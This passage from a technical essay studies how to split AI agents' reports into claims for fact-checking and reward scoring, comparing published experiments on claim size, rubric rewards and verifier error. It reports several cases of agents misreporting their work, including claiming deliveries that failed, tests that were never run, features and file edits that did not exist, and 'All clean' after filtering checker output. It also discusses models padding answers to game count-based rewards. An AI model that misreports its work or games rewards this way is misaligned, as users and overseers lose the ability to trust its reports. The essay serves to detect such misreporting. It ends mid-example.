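When the filter is applied by hand to the eight small facts about the tests and docs, it first removes four. "There were tests" follows from "they were failing", "the agent changed something" follows from "the change was to the code under test", and the two weaker statements about the docs follow from the claim that the agent brought them up to date. Three of the remaining four claims are true, so the score drops from 0.875 to 0.75. If the list of trivial claims also includes that the tests were failing and that the agent edited code,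 two claims remain and the score is 0.5.

The filter therefore depends heavily on its list of trivial claims, and someone would have to write a new list for agent reports. The filter also would not reliably keep a single event as one claim. An agent's edit and a passing test tend to occur together, so the probability of both is higher than the product of their individual probabilities, and the filter would tend to keep them as separate claims.

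### Training on a count of claims

Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained their models to pad, so their results show that the score is easy to inflate, but not that a model would learn to inflate it from the reward. Chen and colleagues provide evidence on whether a model would learn this, having trained the same model several times with different parts of their three-part reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

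| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term, which counts supported claims, produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model whose only information about Leon Wildes was that he was an immigration attorney offered information about immigration law instead, then listed many correct facts about it.

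The relevance term, which judges each answer as a whole, improved the win rate, so the count of fine claims needed a whole-answer judgment alongside it. Even with this term, the win rate fell below 50% when the detail term had the larger weight.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tried to reproduce this method and four others. For this method, it found only one significant improvement over the untrained model, a small rise from 0.325 to 0.342 in the combined measure of precision and recall for biographies after a filter removed irrelevant claims. The rise was no longer significant when the number of claims required for full recall changed from 20 to 23.

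It also found at least one filler claim in 36% of the trained model's biographies. One prompt asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do in general. The reply scored 0.93 on the precision term and 0 on the relevance term, which can add at most 0.1.

However, training doesn't seem to have caused this filler. The untrained model wrote about 1.4 filler claims per biography (all supported claims minus the relevant ones), and the trained model wrote about 1.1. For the more general questions, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4. Other methods that produced long answers had filler in up to 46% of their biographies. The reproduction therefore shows that filler raises the reward, but not that training made the model write more of it.

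The run may have been too short for the model to learn to pad. It covered 400 steps, about 11% of the published training, updated only a small set of added parameters, and hardly raised the reward. The counts of filler are also probably too high. When two people checked a sample, they agreed with the automatic filter on 99% of the claims it kept, but on only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant. The ablations by Chen and colleagues are better evidence that a model learns to pad under enough pressure, although they too rely on automatic judges.

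### Fixing the list before the model writes

Another way to stop a model from inflating the count is to decide what to check before it writes anything. Rubric rewards do this. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, each with a fixed weight, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a verifier judges the answer to meet:

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where gₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not. The answer has no influence on the denominator, so neither splitting nor filler can change it.

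In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions with rubric-based rewards. They checked the training verifier's decisions against three stronger judges and counted a credit as incorrect if all three rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the incorrect share of newly earned credits in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

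The most common cause of incorrect credit was a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. This accounted for 32.9% of the 53,447 incorrect credits, even though the verifier was instructed to accept a criterion only if the answer met all of it. A rule that every part of an event must be true could fail in the same way if one judge applies it to the whole event. It seems safer to have the judge check each part separately and have a program combine the verdicts.

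Problems remained even with better verification. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

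Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the content of the rubrics is a likely cause. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Their evidence is correlational, but it fits the leaked password example above, where a false statement outside the list is not penalized.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, combine a fixed list with a check on everything else. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model, extract the claims, and keep those that Wikipedia supports. After removing duplicates and unimportant items, they have a checklist of about 10 or 11 facts per question. During training, a verifier marks each item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it, and the recall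 reward is

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

The denominator is always the length of the checklist. A related precision term leaves out the missing items. A third term averages a truthfulness score over all the claims in the answer, so it still depends on how the extractor splits them. A separate penalty discourages very long answers.

The table shows what each part contributed for a model with 14 billion parameters. LongWiki and LongFact are two sets of test questions.

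| Factual reward | FActScore | Recall (LongWiki) | Precision (LongWiki) | Win rate (LongFact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

The checklist alone hardly improved accuracy, because it did not penalize claims outside the list. The average over extracted claims alone gave the highest precision, but recall fell by almost half. Together, the two improved both precision and recall. The win rates call for some caution, because the judge was told to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favors long answers.

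For an agent's report, the checklist could contain the state of each of the four tests and of the docs, taken from the user's request and the trace. "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs" would then score 4 out of 5 however much filler the agent added. The checklist would also discourage vague reports, since "I made some changes to the project" includes none of the five items and would score 0. But the tests would again outweigh the docs by four to one unless someone set the weights. A separate check would also have to catch false claims about anything not on the checklist.

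All these experiments used prose answers. No published experiment appears to have trained agents on the accuracy of their reports while changing only the size of the claims. Some current rewards barely respond to reports at all, as a case from Huang and colleagues shows. In two attempts at the same task, an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. The agent admitted in one attempt that the delivery had not worked, but said in the other that it had delivered the clips. Both attempts later succeeded by another route and received the full reward, because the verifier checked only the final state.

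*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained a claim extractor by rewarding it according to the verifier's results. When this was the only reward, the extractor produced substantially fewer claims and generalized less well. An extractor trained this way may therefore drift towards coarse claims, while an agent rewarded for the claim count has a reason to write many small ones.

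Fine claims could still help in training because they provide more feedback per report. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which denser rewards speed up learning but may miss overall quality, while sparser ones capture it but take longer to work. It is an open question how dense the rewards for agent reports should be.

### Why logic can't choose the unit

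In 1974 the philosopher David Miller raised an objection that applies to the idea that everyone could avoid inconsistent splitting, and agree on a score, by always going down to the smallest facts. He was objecting to a theory of truthlikeness, which is how close a false theory comes to the truth. One simple measure of truthlikeness counts the basic facts a theory gets right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection with an example about the weather.

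Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and we invent two new words to describe it. The weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy, or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy, or neither. "Hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" then describes the same weather as "hot, rainy and windy". But the number of errors in a forecast depends on which words the scorer counts.

| Forecast | Errors in hot, rainy, windy | Errors in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
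|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | 1 |

The top forecast is wrong only about the heat. In the new words it makes three errors, because the actual weather is both Minnesotan and Arizonan, while weather that is rainy and windy but not hot is neither. The bottom forecast gets all three ordinary facts wrong, but in the new words its only error is about the heat. Weather that is neither hot nor rainy counts as Minnesotan, and weather that is neither hot nor windy counts as Arizonan, so the forecast gets both of those right.

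There is no logical reason to reject the new words, even though they look artificial. Someone who grew up with "Minnesotan" could define "rainy" as "either both hot and Minnesotan or neither", so each vocabulary can be defined in terms of the other in the same way.

The encyclopedia describes two replies that philosophers still defend. One is that some properties are more fundamental than others, and a count should include only the more fundamental ones. But it is hard to find out which properties those are, and nobody can estimate how close a theory is to the truth without knowing. In the other reply, Pavel Tichý argues that the two descriptions express different propositions, so the two counts don't conflict.

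The same reversal can happen with an agent's report. Call the four tests A, B, C and D, and suppose only D still fails. A checker can split the claim that the agent fixed all four into "A passes", "B passes", "C passes" and "D passes", of which three are true. It can also split the claim into "D passes", "A has the same result as D", "B has the same result as D" and "C has the same result as D". Together these are equivalent to the first four, but all of them are false. The score is 0.75 for the first split and 0 for the second, even though both contain four claims and leave nothing out.

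The rule with one weight per event passes this test for the wording inside an event, because both lists contain at least one false claim and the event fails either way. But the score still depends on the choice of events. "The agent fixed the tests" and "the agent updated the docs" could become "the agent fixed the tests" and "the agent did both jobs or neither". The two versions mean the same thing, but if one test still fails and the docs are correct, the report scores 1/2 in the first and 0 in the second.

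The choice of unit therefore has to depend on what people will do with the verdicts. A developer who plans to fix the remaining failures needs to know which tests fail, so one claim per test is useful, but a claim that A and D have the same result is not. A release manager who will block the release if any test fails needs only one claim about all the tests.

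## Fitting claim size to the checker and the evidence

How a developer plans to use the verdicts narrows the choice of claim size, but claim size also affects how often the checker makes mistakes. In experiments on prose, splitting claims before checking them has raised accuracy by as much as 26 points, lowered it by as much as 28, and sometimes made no difference. These results differ mostly because the experiments used different checkers, evidence, and rules for combining verdicts, and because the splits left out different information.

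### Atomicity and the size each checker prefers

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure the size of a claim by its atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of pieces of information)

A claim with one piece of information has an atomicity of 0, one with two pieces has 1, and one with four has 2. Despite the name, a higher atomicity means a coarser claim. Lu and colleagues treated each of FActScore's human-annotated facts as one piece of information and repeatedly merged them in pairs until some claims contained sixteen facts. They also split single facts into nearly empty statements, such as "String exists" (The String is a collection of poetry), and gave these an atomicity of −1.

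Like FActScore's definition, the formula doesn't specify what counts as one piece. "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs" has atomicity 1 if each of the two actions counts as a piece, and 3 if each of the eight small facts does.

To compare sizes without labeling every new claim by hand, Lu and colleagues used verification confidence, the gap between the probabilities that the checker gives to "true" and "false":

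confidence = |P(true) − P(false)|

A checker that gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" 0.1 has a confidence of 0.8. Across the models and claim sizes tested, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88. The table shows the claim size at which confidence peaked for three models that received retrieved passages as evidence.

| Checker | Preferred atomicity | Facts per claim |
|---|---|---|
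| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0 | 1 |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 1 | 2 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters, trained on FActScore data | 2 | 4 |

The preferred claim size also changed when the same model received worked examples or no help instead of the passages, so it depends on the whole checking set-up. Confidence is an imperfect guide to choosing a size, because a checker can be confidently wrong. A claim that joins four facts is also more likely to be false than a claim with one, so a checker may become more confident on large claims simply by rejecting them.

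Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to choose the size, leaving the extractor and the checker unchanged. The method, dynamic decomposition, works as follows:

1. The network looks at the current list of claims and decides whether to split the next one, taking larger claims first.
2. If it decides to split, the extractor divides the claim in two, and the checker judges both halves.
3. The network's reward is the average confidence on the two halves minus the confidence on the original claim.
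4. The process continues until the network has decided to leave every remaining claim whole.

If confidence is 0.5 on the original claim and 0.6 and 0.7 on the halves, the reward is 0.15. With Llama 3 as the checker, the learned policy raised confidence by an average of 0.07 over four fixed splitting prompts on claims of two or four facts.

The reported average gain in accuracy, 0.12, covers only claims written by PerplexityAI, a search-based chatbot. Lu and colleagues describe the gains for ChatGPT's claims as negligible, but averaging their published figures in the same way gives a loss of about 0.11, even though confidence rose. Across both sources, accuracy barely changed.

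### How errors add up when every part must pass

The rule for combining verdicts probably explains much of this difference. Lu and colleagues counted a claim as true only if the checker accepted all its parts, so each extra part was another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. The scoring rule with one weight per event also requires every part to be accepted, so it has the same problem.

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a true part 2% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then wrongly rejects a true action split into n parts with probability

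1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Parts | True actions wrongly rejected | Error rate per part that would keep the total at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 0.25% |

Two percent is a realistic starting point, since FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.24% of the faithful claims in coding agents' reports. Small parts may well be easier to judge, but the last column shows how much easier they would have to be. (Under factual precision, which averages the verdicts, a true action would still score 0.98 on average however many parts it had. Only a perfect score would become less likely.)

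Splitting also has a benefit, because a false part is easier to notice when it stands alone. FaithDetector missed about 13% of unfaithful claims. Suppose that splitting an action into four parts cut the chance of missing its one false part to 5%, an invented figure. The checker would then accept the whole action only if it also accepted the three true parts, which happens 94% of the time, so it would wrongly accept 4.7% of such actions. For 1,000 actions of which 200 contain a false part, roughly the rate in the annotated reports, the expected errors are:

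| | True actions rejected | False actions accepted | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked whole | 16 | 26 | 42 |
| Checked in four parts | 62 | 9 | 71 |

Splitting makes the checker stricter. It catches 17 more false actions but wrongly rejects 46 more true ones. That may be a good trade-off before a risky deployment, but it may be a poor one for a reward meant to favor honest reports. If most of the actions contained a false part, splitting would also reduce total errors.

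Lu and colleagues' published accuracy figures fit this account. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, six of the twelve results for the fixed prompts are exactly 0.835, and on PerplexityAI's, five of the twelve are exactly 0.392. Different splits would be unlikely to produce identical scores unless the checker was rejecting every claim, which would make its accuracy equal the share of claims that were false. The learned policy probably rejected fewer claims, which would raise accuracy where most claims were true, as with PerplexityAI, and lower it where most were false, as with ChatGPT.

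The checker's errors are not independent when several verdicts rest on the same mistake. For example, a checker that confuses an old test run with the latest one may reject all four claims about the tests. When errors coincide like this, the total error rate stays close to 2% however many parts there are. If they never coincided, the rate for eight parts would rise to 16%. Real checkers usually fall between these rates, probably closer to 2% when one model judges all the parts from the same passage of the trace. But shared mistakes also reduce the benefit of splitting, because a checker that misreads the passage will also misread it when judging the false part.

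### Why experiments on splitting disagree

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) noted that some studies had found improvements from splitting and others declines. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared whole and split claims on a benchmark of ten datasets. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) varied the evidence that accompanied each part. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gave one checker the output of two splitters. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) studied claims involving numbers and dates. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) divided each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how.

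The table shows a selection of their results. The measures differ between rows, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | Checker | Whole | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiniCheck*, all datasets | GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 |
| Akhter and colleagues, rumors, separate evidence and correct verdicts for each part | Qwen3-14B | 56.4 | 62.7 |
| Akhter and colleagues, MMM-Fact, the same evidence repeated for each part | Qwen3-14B | 75.5 | 68.8 |
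| Tran and colleagues, scientific claims, their own splitter | Qwen3-8B, trained for checking | 54.1 | 79.9 |
| Tran and colleagues, claims about COVID-19, FActScore prompt | Qwen3-8B, trained for checking | 69.1 | 49.4 |
| Chungkham and colleagues, numerical claims, best of ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| Dey and Collomosse, claims about Wikipedia facts | Gemma2-9B | 88.7 | 61.1 |

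How much splitting helps depends partly on how well the checker already handles several facts at once. According to Lu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues found that splitting helps weaker checkers more than stronger ones because it gives them simpler claims. GPT-4's gain of 0.3 points fits that pattern, and it required two to four times as many checks. Running GPT-4 on the benchmark cost $212 with splitting, up from $107.

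However, not every weak checker gains from splitting. Among seven small specialized checkers in *MiniCheck*, the effect of splitting ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. The best of the seven lost 1.4 points. Its training data included pairs of documents that were identical except that one lacked a sentence needed to support a fact in the claim. This training taught it to look for each fact inside a larger claim, so it had less to gain from splitting.

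Something similar may have happened with the numerical claims. Chungkham and colleagues had the model reason through each claim ten times, and a second model chose the best attempt. They argue that the ten attempts already covered the claim's aspects, while some of the sub-questions drew attention to details that weren't central to it. Most of the drop came from claims whose correct label was "conflicting", where the score fell from 40.3 to 35.2. When a majority vote chose the answer, splitting barely changed the overall score (46.2 without it and 46.4 with it).

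The evidence matters as much as the checker. Akhter and colleagues split 399 rumors from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the passages that settled each part. When the model received those passages along with the annotators' verdicts on the parts, its F1 rose by 0.0625. When it received the verdicts but the same full evidence was repeated after every part, its F1 rose by only 0.0229, too little to distinguish from chance. On MMM-Fact, a general fact-checking dataset, its F1 fell by 0.0672 when it received the repeated evidence without verdicts.

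Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting works when the evidence is closely matched to each part, but their results show that matching alone isn't enough. Without the annotators' verdicts, the matched passages gave an F1 of 0.549, below the 0.564 for checking the rumors whole. The gain of 0.0625 is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what to expect from a working system, since a checker that already has correct verdicts on all the parts has little left to do.

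Predicted verdicts did less harm when the evidence was matched. With Qwen3-14B's verdicts on the parts, F1 was 0.596 with matched passages and 0.434 with repeated evidence. A weaker model that left 35% of the parts unverified did almost as well with matched passages, at 0.584, although its scores varied widely between runs. Akhter and colleagues recommend checkers that withhold a verdict when uncertain, which for agent reports would mean keeping an "unresolved" label.

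Splitting can also remove information the checker needs. With the same checker, the splitter built by Tran and colleagues raised accuracy on the COVID-19 claims by about 2 points, while the FActScore prompt lowered it by about 20. They attribute the drop to over-splitting and lost qualifiers. In other datasets, the FActScore prompt removed the number from "1,000 years" and turned what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of belief. These errors change the claim's meaning, and a coarser split could introduce them too.

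Tran and colleagues also describe their combining rule in two ways, once as a majority vote and once as a rule that any refuted part refutes the whole. Their own example is a claim that a gene variant has two effects on neurons and causes a third, and only the third part is false. A majority vote would accept this claim by two to one, while the stricter rule would reject it. Without knowing which rule produced the scores, readers can't tell how much of the 26-point gain on scientific claims came from the splitting.

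Results for a trained extractor suggest that medium-sized claims often work well. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* rewarded an extractor for the checker's accuracy, correct formatting and meeting a list of quality criteria. The table compares the extractor's average F1 over six test settings with those of three other methods.

| Splitting method | Average number of claims | F1 |
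|---|---|---|
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.66 | 65.9 |
| Trained extractor | 8.14 | 71.8 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.33 | 69.8 |
| FActScore prompt | 22.92 | 65.5 |

VeriScore and the trained extractor produced almost the same number of claims but differed by 2 points, so claim size wasn't the only factor. Dynamic decomposition also used a different checker from the others, but its failure on one set of long chatbot answers was typical of coarse claims. It recognized 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones, compared with 61% and 50% for the trained extractor.

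The trained extractor was partly fitted to one checker. When a different checker judged its claims from the same long answers, F1 fell from 59.2 to 18.7. The second checker tended to reject claims, and each answer contained about thirty claims. Anyone who replaces the checker may therefore have to choose the claim size again.

### Finding evidence in parts and judging the whole

Splitting a report helps a checker find evidence for each detail and determines how many verdicts the checker gives. A system can separate these two functions. *MiniCheck* similarly notes in a footnote that searching for evidence may still require small facts, even if comparing claims with that evidence does not.

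Dey and Collomosse first tested a method that found a supporting or contradicting passage for each part of a claim and built a verdict from the parts. It was less accurate than judging claims directly in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. They then added a step in which the model looked for a passage that supported or contradicted the complete claim and revised the verdict accordingly. This recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy on average. In the worst case, accuracy had fallen from 88.7% to 61.1%, and the extra step raised it to 78.7%.

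Direct judgment was still more accurate in most of these cases, but it often cited poor evidence. On one dataset, a Llama model that judged claims directly was right 67.4% of the time, but the evidence it cited established the claim in only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts. With splitting and the extra step, accuracy was 53.8%, and the evidence established the claim in 68.1% of "supported" verdicts. A second language model judged whether the evidence established the claim, and it agreed well with human-selected evidence in a separate test.

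The extra step doesn't reliably prevent a claim about an event from being accepted when several documents each support one part of it but describe different events. Dey and Collomosse added another check for such combinations, which compares the complete claim with three-sentence passages.

### Matching the check to the claims in an agent's report

None of these experiments tested agents' reports, so applying their results to traces is an inference. Most of the checkers were also small (3 to 14 billion parameters) or old (the GPT-4 generation) by current standards. A current model may follow a long claim more reliably and so gain less from splitting. The closest evidence from agents comes from FaithDetector, which used a current model, but nobody has run it on the same reports split into claims of several sizes.

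The case for fine claims is clearest when a program can check them. Each test has its own line in the output, which provides the matched evidence that prose checkers usually lack. One run on the delivered files can check all four claims about the tests in the running example, so splitting them adds almost no work. If the outcomes are reliable, splitting doesn't increase the chance of an error either, because 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ is 0 for any number of claims n. File comparisons have the same advantage for claims such as "I left the configuration file unchanged".

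A program can verify only what it measures. If a test sometimes fails at random, its errors have to be included in the error calculation again, and a test can pass because the agent weakened it rather than repaired the code. The extractor also has to translate the claim into the right check. For "The config file is unchanged", the program has to compare the file with the version from before the agent started work, not with the agent's last saved version, which may already include the agent's changes.

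Other claims need a model to read and interpret the trace. Checking "I updated the docs to match the new behavior" requires knowing what the behavior was, what the agent changed and which passages of the README describe that behavior. It is probably better to give the model the whole event unit in this case, because asking about each part separately would repeat much of the same reading.

The model should also receive the part of the trace that bears on the claim. Repeating the full trace for every small claim would resemble the repeated-evidence setup, where splitting did not help. A tool that links claims to edits and test runs, like the one Kim and colleagues built, could select a shorter part. But the selection must include any later edits to the same files, since a passing test result may no longer hold after them.

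To avoid the mistake that rubric judges often made with two-part criteria, the model can record a finding for each slot in a single reading, and a program can reject the event if any finding contradicts the claim. If a finding is uncertain, the model can reconsider that slot against the whole claim before the program counts it. This extra step comes from Dey and Collomosse and should prevent some of the false rejections in the error arithmetic, but no one has published a test of it on agents' traces.

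## Splitting a full report step by step

The procedure below splits an agent's report into event units. It draws on the arguments about coarse and fine claims and on published rules for splitting agents' answers and reports. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on agent reports, so each step comes with a reason, and a developer who disagrees with the reason can change the step.

### The procedure

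1. Mark everything the agent asserts about its work: actions it took, things it left alone, and results. Leave out greetings, plans, advice and offers of further help.
2. Find the actions and the resulting states, and note any cause or order that links them.
3. Split two parts if one could be true while the other is false, and if different evidence would settle them.
4. Stop splitting when a part is only a presupposition, or when no reader would care about it on its own.
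5. Merge statements that repeat the same thing about the same state.
6. Give every claim a weight before splitting anything further.

Deciding what to mark is mostly easy. Yang and colleagues leave out general explanations of how a tool works but keep a diagnosis of the problem the agent was working on. Hedged statements need more care. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a technical support agent's extractor whose prompt excludes hedging language such as "this might be". In an agent's report, the hedge should stay in the claim. "This should fix the leak" is weaker than "this fixes the leak", so removing "should" would hold the agent to more than it wrote. Leaving out hedged statements altogether would let an agent avoid checks by hedging everything.

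*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) offers a simple set of claim types for finding actions and states. The paper extracts claims from the final messages of more than 5,000 coding sessions and labels each as an action, a non-action ("I did not modify the config") or an outcome. About 63% were actions, 32% outcomes and 5% non-actions.

The links between actions and results must be listed before a report is split, or the split will lose them. The extractor in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* picks out the checkable part of a sentence, makes it self-contained, lists relations such as cause, time order and negation, and only then writes the claims. There is little evidence that the order itself helps. Without training, the four-step prompt's F1 was about 0.6 points below that of the VeriScore prompt, which also included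 worked examples.

The splitting rule has two conditions because either one alone would split too much. *AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026), a benchmark of financial agents, uses only the condition about truth. Its extractor splits a conjunction whenever either part can be "independently supported or rejected". For a test suite, this would allow a separate claim for every test, since any test can fail while the others pass. The other condition, that the claims need different evidence, prevents this because one test run checks them all.

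The most important difference in evidence is between the trace and the environment state. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) graded personal-assistant agents on 2,586 criteria, 411 about process and the rest about outcome. Its verifier, which reads both trace and state, scored an F1 of 0.97 on the process criteria, compared with 0.90 for the strongest rival, which could inspect only the state. The gap was smaller on outcome criteria, at 0.96 to 0.93. The two verifiers differ in other ways too, but this pattern is what one would expect if checking some claims requires the trace.

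*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which audits research papers written by agents, also separates claims that an auditor can check by reading the code from claims that require running it. In a coding report, an auditor can confirm that the agent renamed a function by reading the files, but has to run the program to find out whether a memory leak has stopped.

The test of reader interest keeps the rule from splitting one verb into two claims. "I fixed the failing tests" meets both conditions for a split, but it stays one claim because nobody needs to know that the agent edited something unless the edit worked. Presuppositions stay inside the claim for a similar reason. If an agent writes "I fixed the leak" and there never was one, the claim fails, and the checker can note why without a separate claim that a leak existed.

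The merging step follows Yang and colleagues, who combine statements of the same proposition about the same state and keep a link to each place it occurs. For example, "All tests pass" at the top of a report and "test suite is green" at the bottom become one claim. "The tests passed before the refactor" and "the tests pass now" stay separate because they concern different versions of the code.

The last step before anyone lists individual tests or files is to assign weights. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instructs a critic model to list a task's requirements before it runs any checks, with a weight of 3 for core requirements, 2 for important ones and 1 for the rest. The critic's output has no field for these weights, and its verdict covers the work as a whole, so the weights can only guide what the critic focuses on. If the score will serve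 as a reward, a program should apply the weights. One workable scheme gives 3 to each result the user requested, 2 to other changes and results, and 1 to intermediate steps. If each event has one fixed weight, splitting it into more claims doesn't change the score.

### Hard cases

The word "and" can join two actions or two objects of one action. "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs" reports two actions, so it becomes two claims. "I updated the README and the changelog" reports one action on two objects, so it stays one claim with both files listed beneath it. The agent could have made the same claim by writing "the docs", and its score shouldn't depend on that choice. However, objects that the user would treat very differently, such as a staging server and a production server, get separate claims.

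If every object becomes a claim, one mistake can be counted several times. In a case from *AgentSWE*, an agent built on GPT-5.5 reported that a script now had five features, including safer file writing and checks on the data format. The report described a later version that the agent had discarded, and the delivered script was byte for byte the same as the one the agent had started with. Listing the five features under one claim counts this mistake once instead of up to five times.

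Plurals and counts work the same way. "The failing tests" and "seven files" each stay in one claim, with the items listed beneath it. The checker marks each item and gives the verdict with a finding such as "six of seven". The list also separates two errors that a verdict of "false" alone would not distinguish. The agent may have missed a seventh file that still contains the old name, or it may have miscounted because only six files ever contained the name, in which case the work may be complete.

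Sometimes the log doesn't show every item behind a count. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports of "modified 39 files" and "added 62 new tests" where the log showed a handful of edits and a commit. A checker can still count the changed files and new tests if it has the project's files from before and after the session. If it has only the log, it should mark such a claim as unsupported.

"I ran the tests and they pass" becomes two claims, that the agent ran the tests, which can be checked in the trace, and that the tests pass, which can be checked on the delivered files. These are separate claims because running a test doesn't make it pass, whereas "fixed" describes a single action with its result. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only run text searches through the test files.

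One of the two parts can also hold without the other when the agent did run a check. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a program for finding code errors, filtered the output down to a line reading "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied", and reported "All clean." The check had taken place, but the line didn't establish that there were no errors, and a later run found one.

A checker that runs the tests itself must not treat its own run as evidence that the agent ran them. *ProRe* (2025), a reward system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, has a similar rule. Its evaluator inspects the device after the agent has finished, and its guidelines forbid claims about the evaluator's own actions.

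A report that says only "All tests pass" should still yield both claims, that the agent ran the tests and that they all passed. A reader takes the sentence as the result of a test run. If it yielded only one claim, an agent could reduce the number of claims by leaving out "I ran the tests".

"I renamed the function to stop the leak" gives the agent's aim, so the extractor should record the aim as part of the rename and not add a claim that the leak has stopped. But "I renamed the function, which fixes the leak" asserts a result, so the extractor should add a claim that the rename fixes the leak. An agent could avoid having its results checked by always writing "to", but a checker would still find a missing result by checking a completeness claim elsewhere in the report or a checklist of what the user asked for.

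When a report says an action had some result, the result gets its own claim if the action would matter without it. For example, a report that a rename stopped a leak contains two claims, because users care about the rename either way, since any code that still uses the old name will break. But "I patched the tokenizer, which fixed the crash" stays one claim, because the patch's only purpose was to fix the crash.

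Yang and colleagues collected a case that shows why the result often needs separate checking. A user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a setup routine and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The calls were there, but the routine skipped every command because each block of commands began with a comment. The user saw the same errors again.

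A causal claim contains both the result and the statement that the action produced it, and the two can stay together. If the leak has stopped for some other reason, the checker can mark the claim unsupported and note that the leak is gone.

"No other changes" is one claim about everything the report doesn't list. Turning it into a claim for each untouched file would give an agent thousands of true claims in a large project. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count a non-action as supported if no entry in the log touches the named file. That works for "I did not modify the config", but "no other changes" names no file, and a script can change files that the command running it doesn't name. It is safer to check the claim by comparing the whole project before and after the agent's work.

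A claim that the agent edited only certain files can be accurate in a report that is otherwise wrong. Zhang and colleagues show a report that began "Done. I edited only" one named file, then said the agent had replaced words there with permitted synonyms. The automatic grader failed the work because some of the replacements broke the rule about permitted words, not because of edits to other files. Splitting this passage should therefore give separate claims for the limit on edits, the synonyms and the completion of the task.

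"Done" is a claim that everything the user requested is finished. It gets one verdict, with the requested results listed beneath it. Sanayei and colleagues give the example of an agent that replied only "Done—report updated" after a task with 51 recorded events, which their verifier graded on 30 criteria. Those criteria are sensible for grading the work, but using them to split the report would go too far, because one requires the agent to have consulted a particular bank account before giving a total, and the agent doesn't claim that by saying "Done". If the user asked for one thing and the report already claims it, "Done" repeats that claim and merges with it.

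A heading counts as a claim only if it asserts something, as "Memory leak fixed" does but "Changes" doesn't. *AgenticFinBench* excludes all headings, which would be risky for reports where the agent puts its main result in a heading. If the bullets under a heading list the parts of one action, such as the names of seven files, the heading is the claim and the bullets are its items. If the bullets report different actions, each bullet is a separate claim.

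A heading can also be stronger than its bullets, such as "All tests pass" above "one test skipped". If the reader would see both at once, it seems best to read them together and write the qualified claim. If the heading were checked alone, the agent would lose credit even though it disclosed the exception.

### The 42-test report

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a function from `load` to `read` in seven files, stop a memory leak and update the docs. The agent reports:

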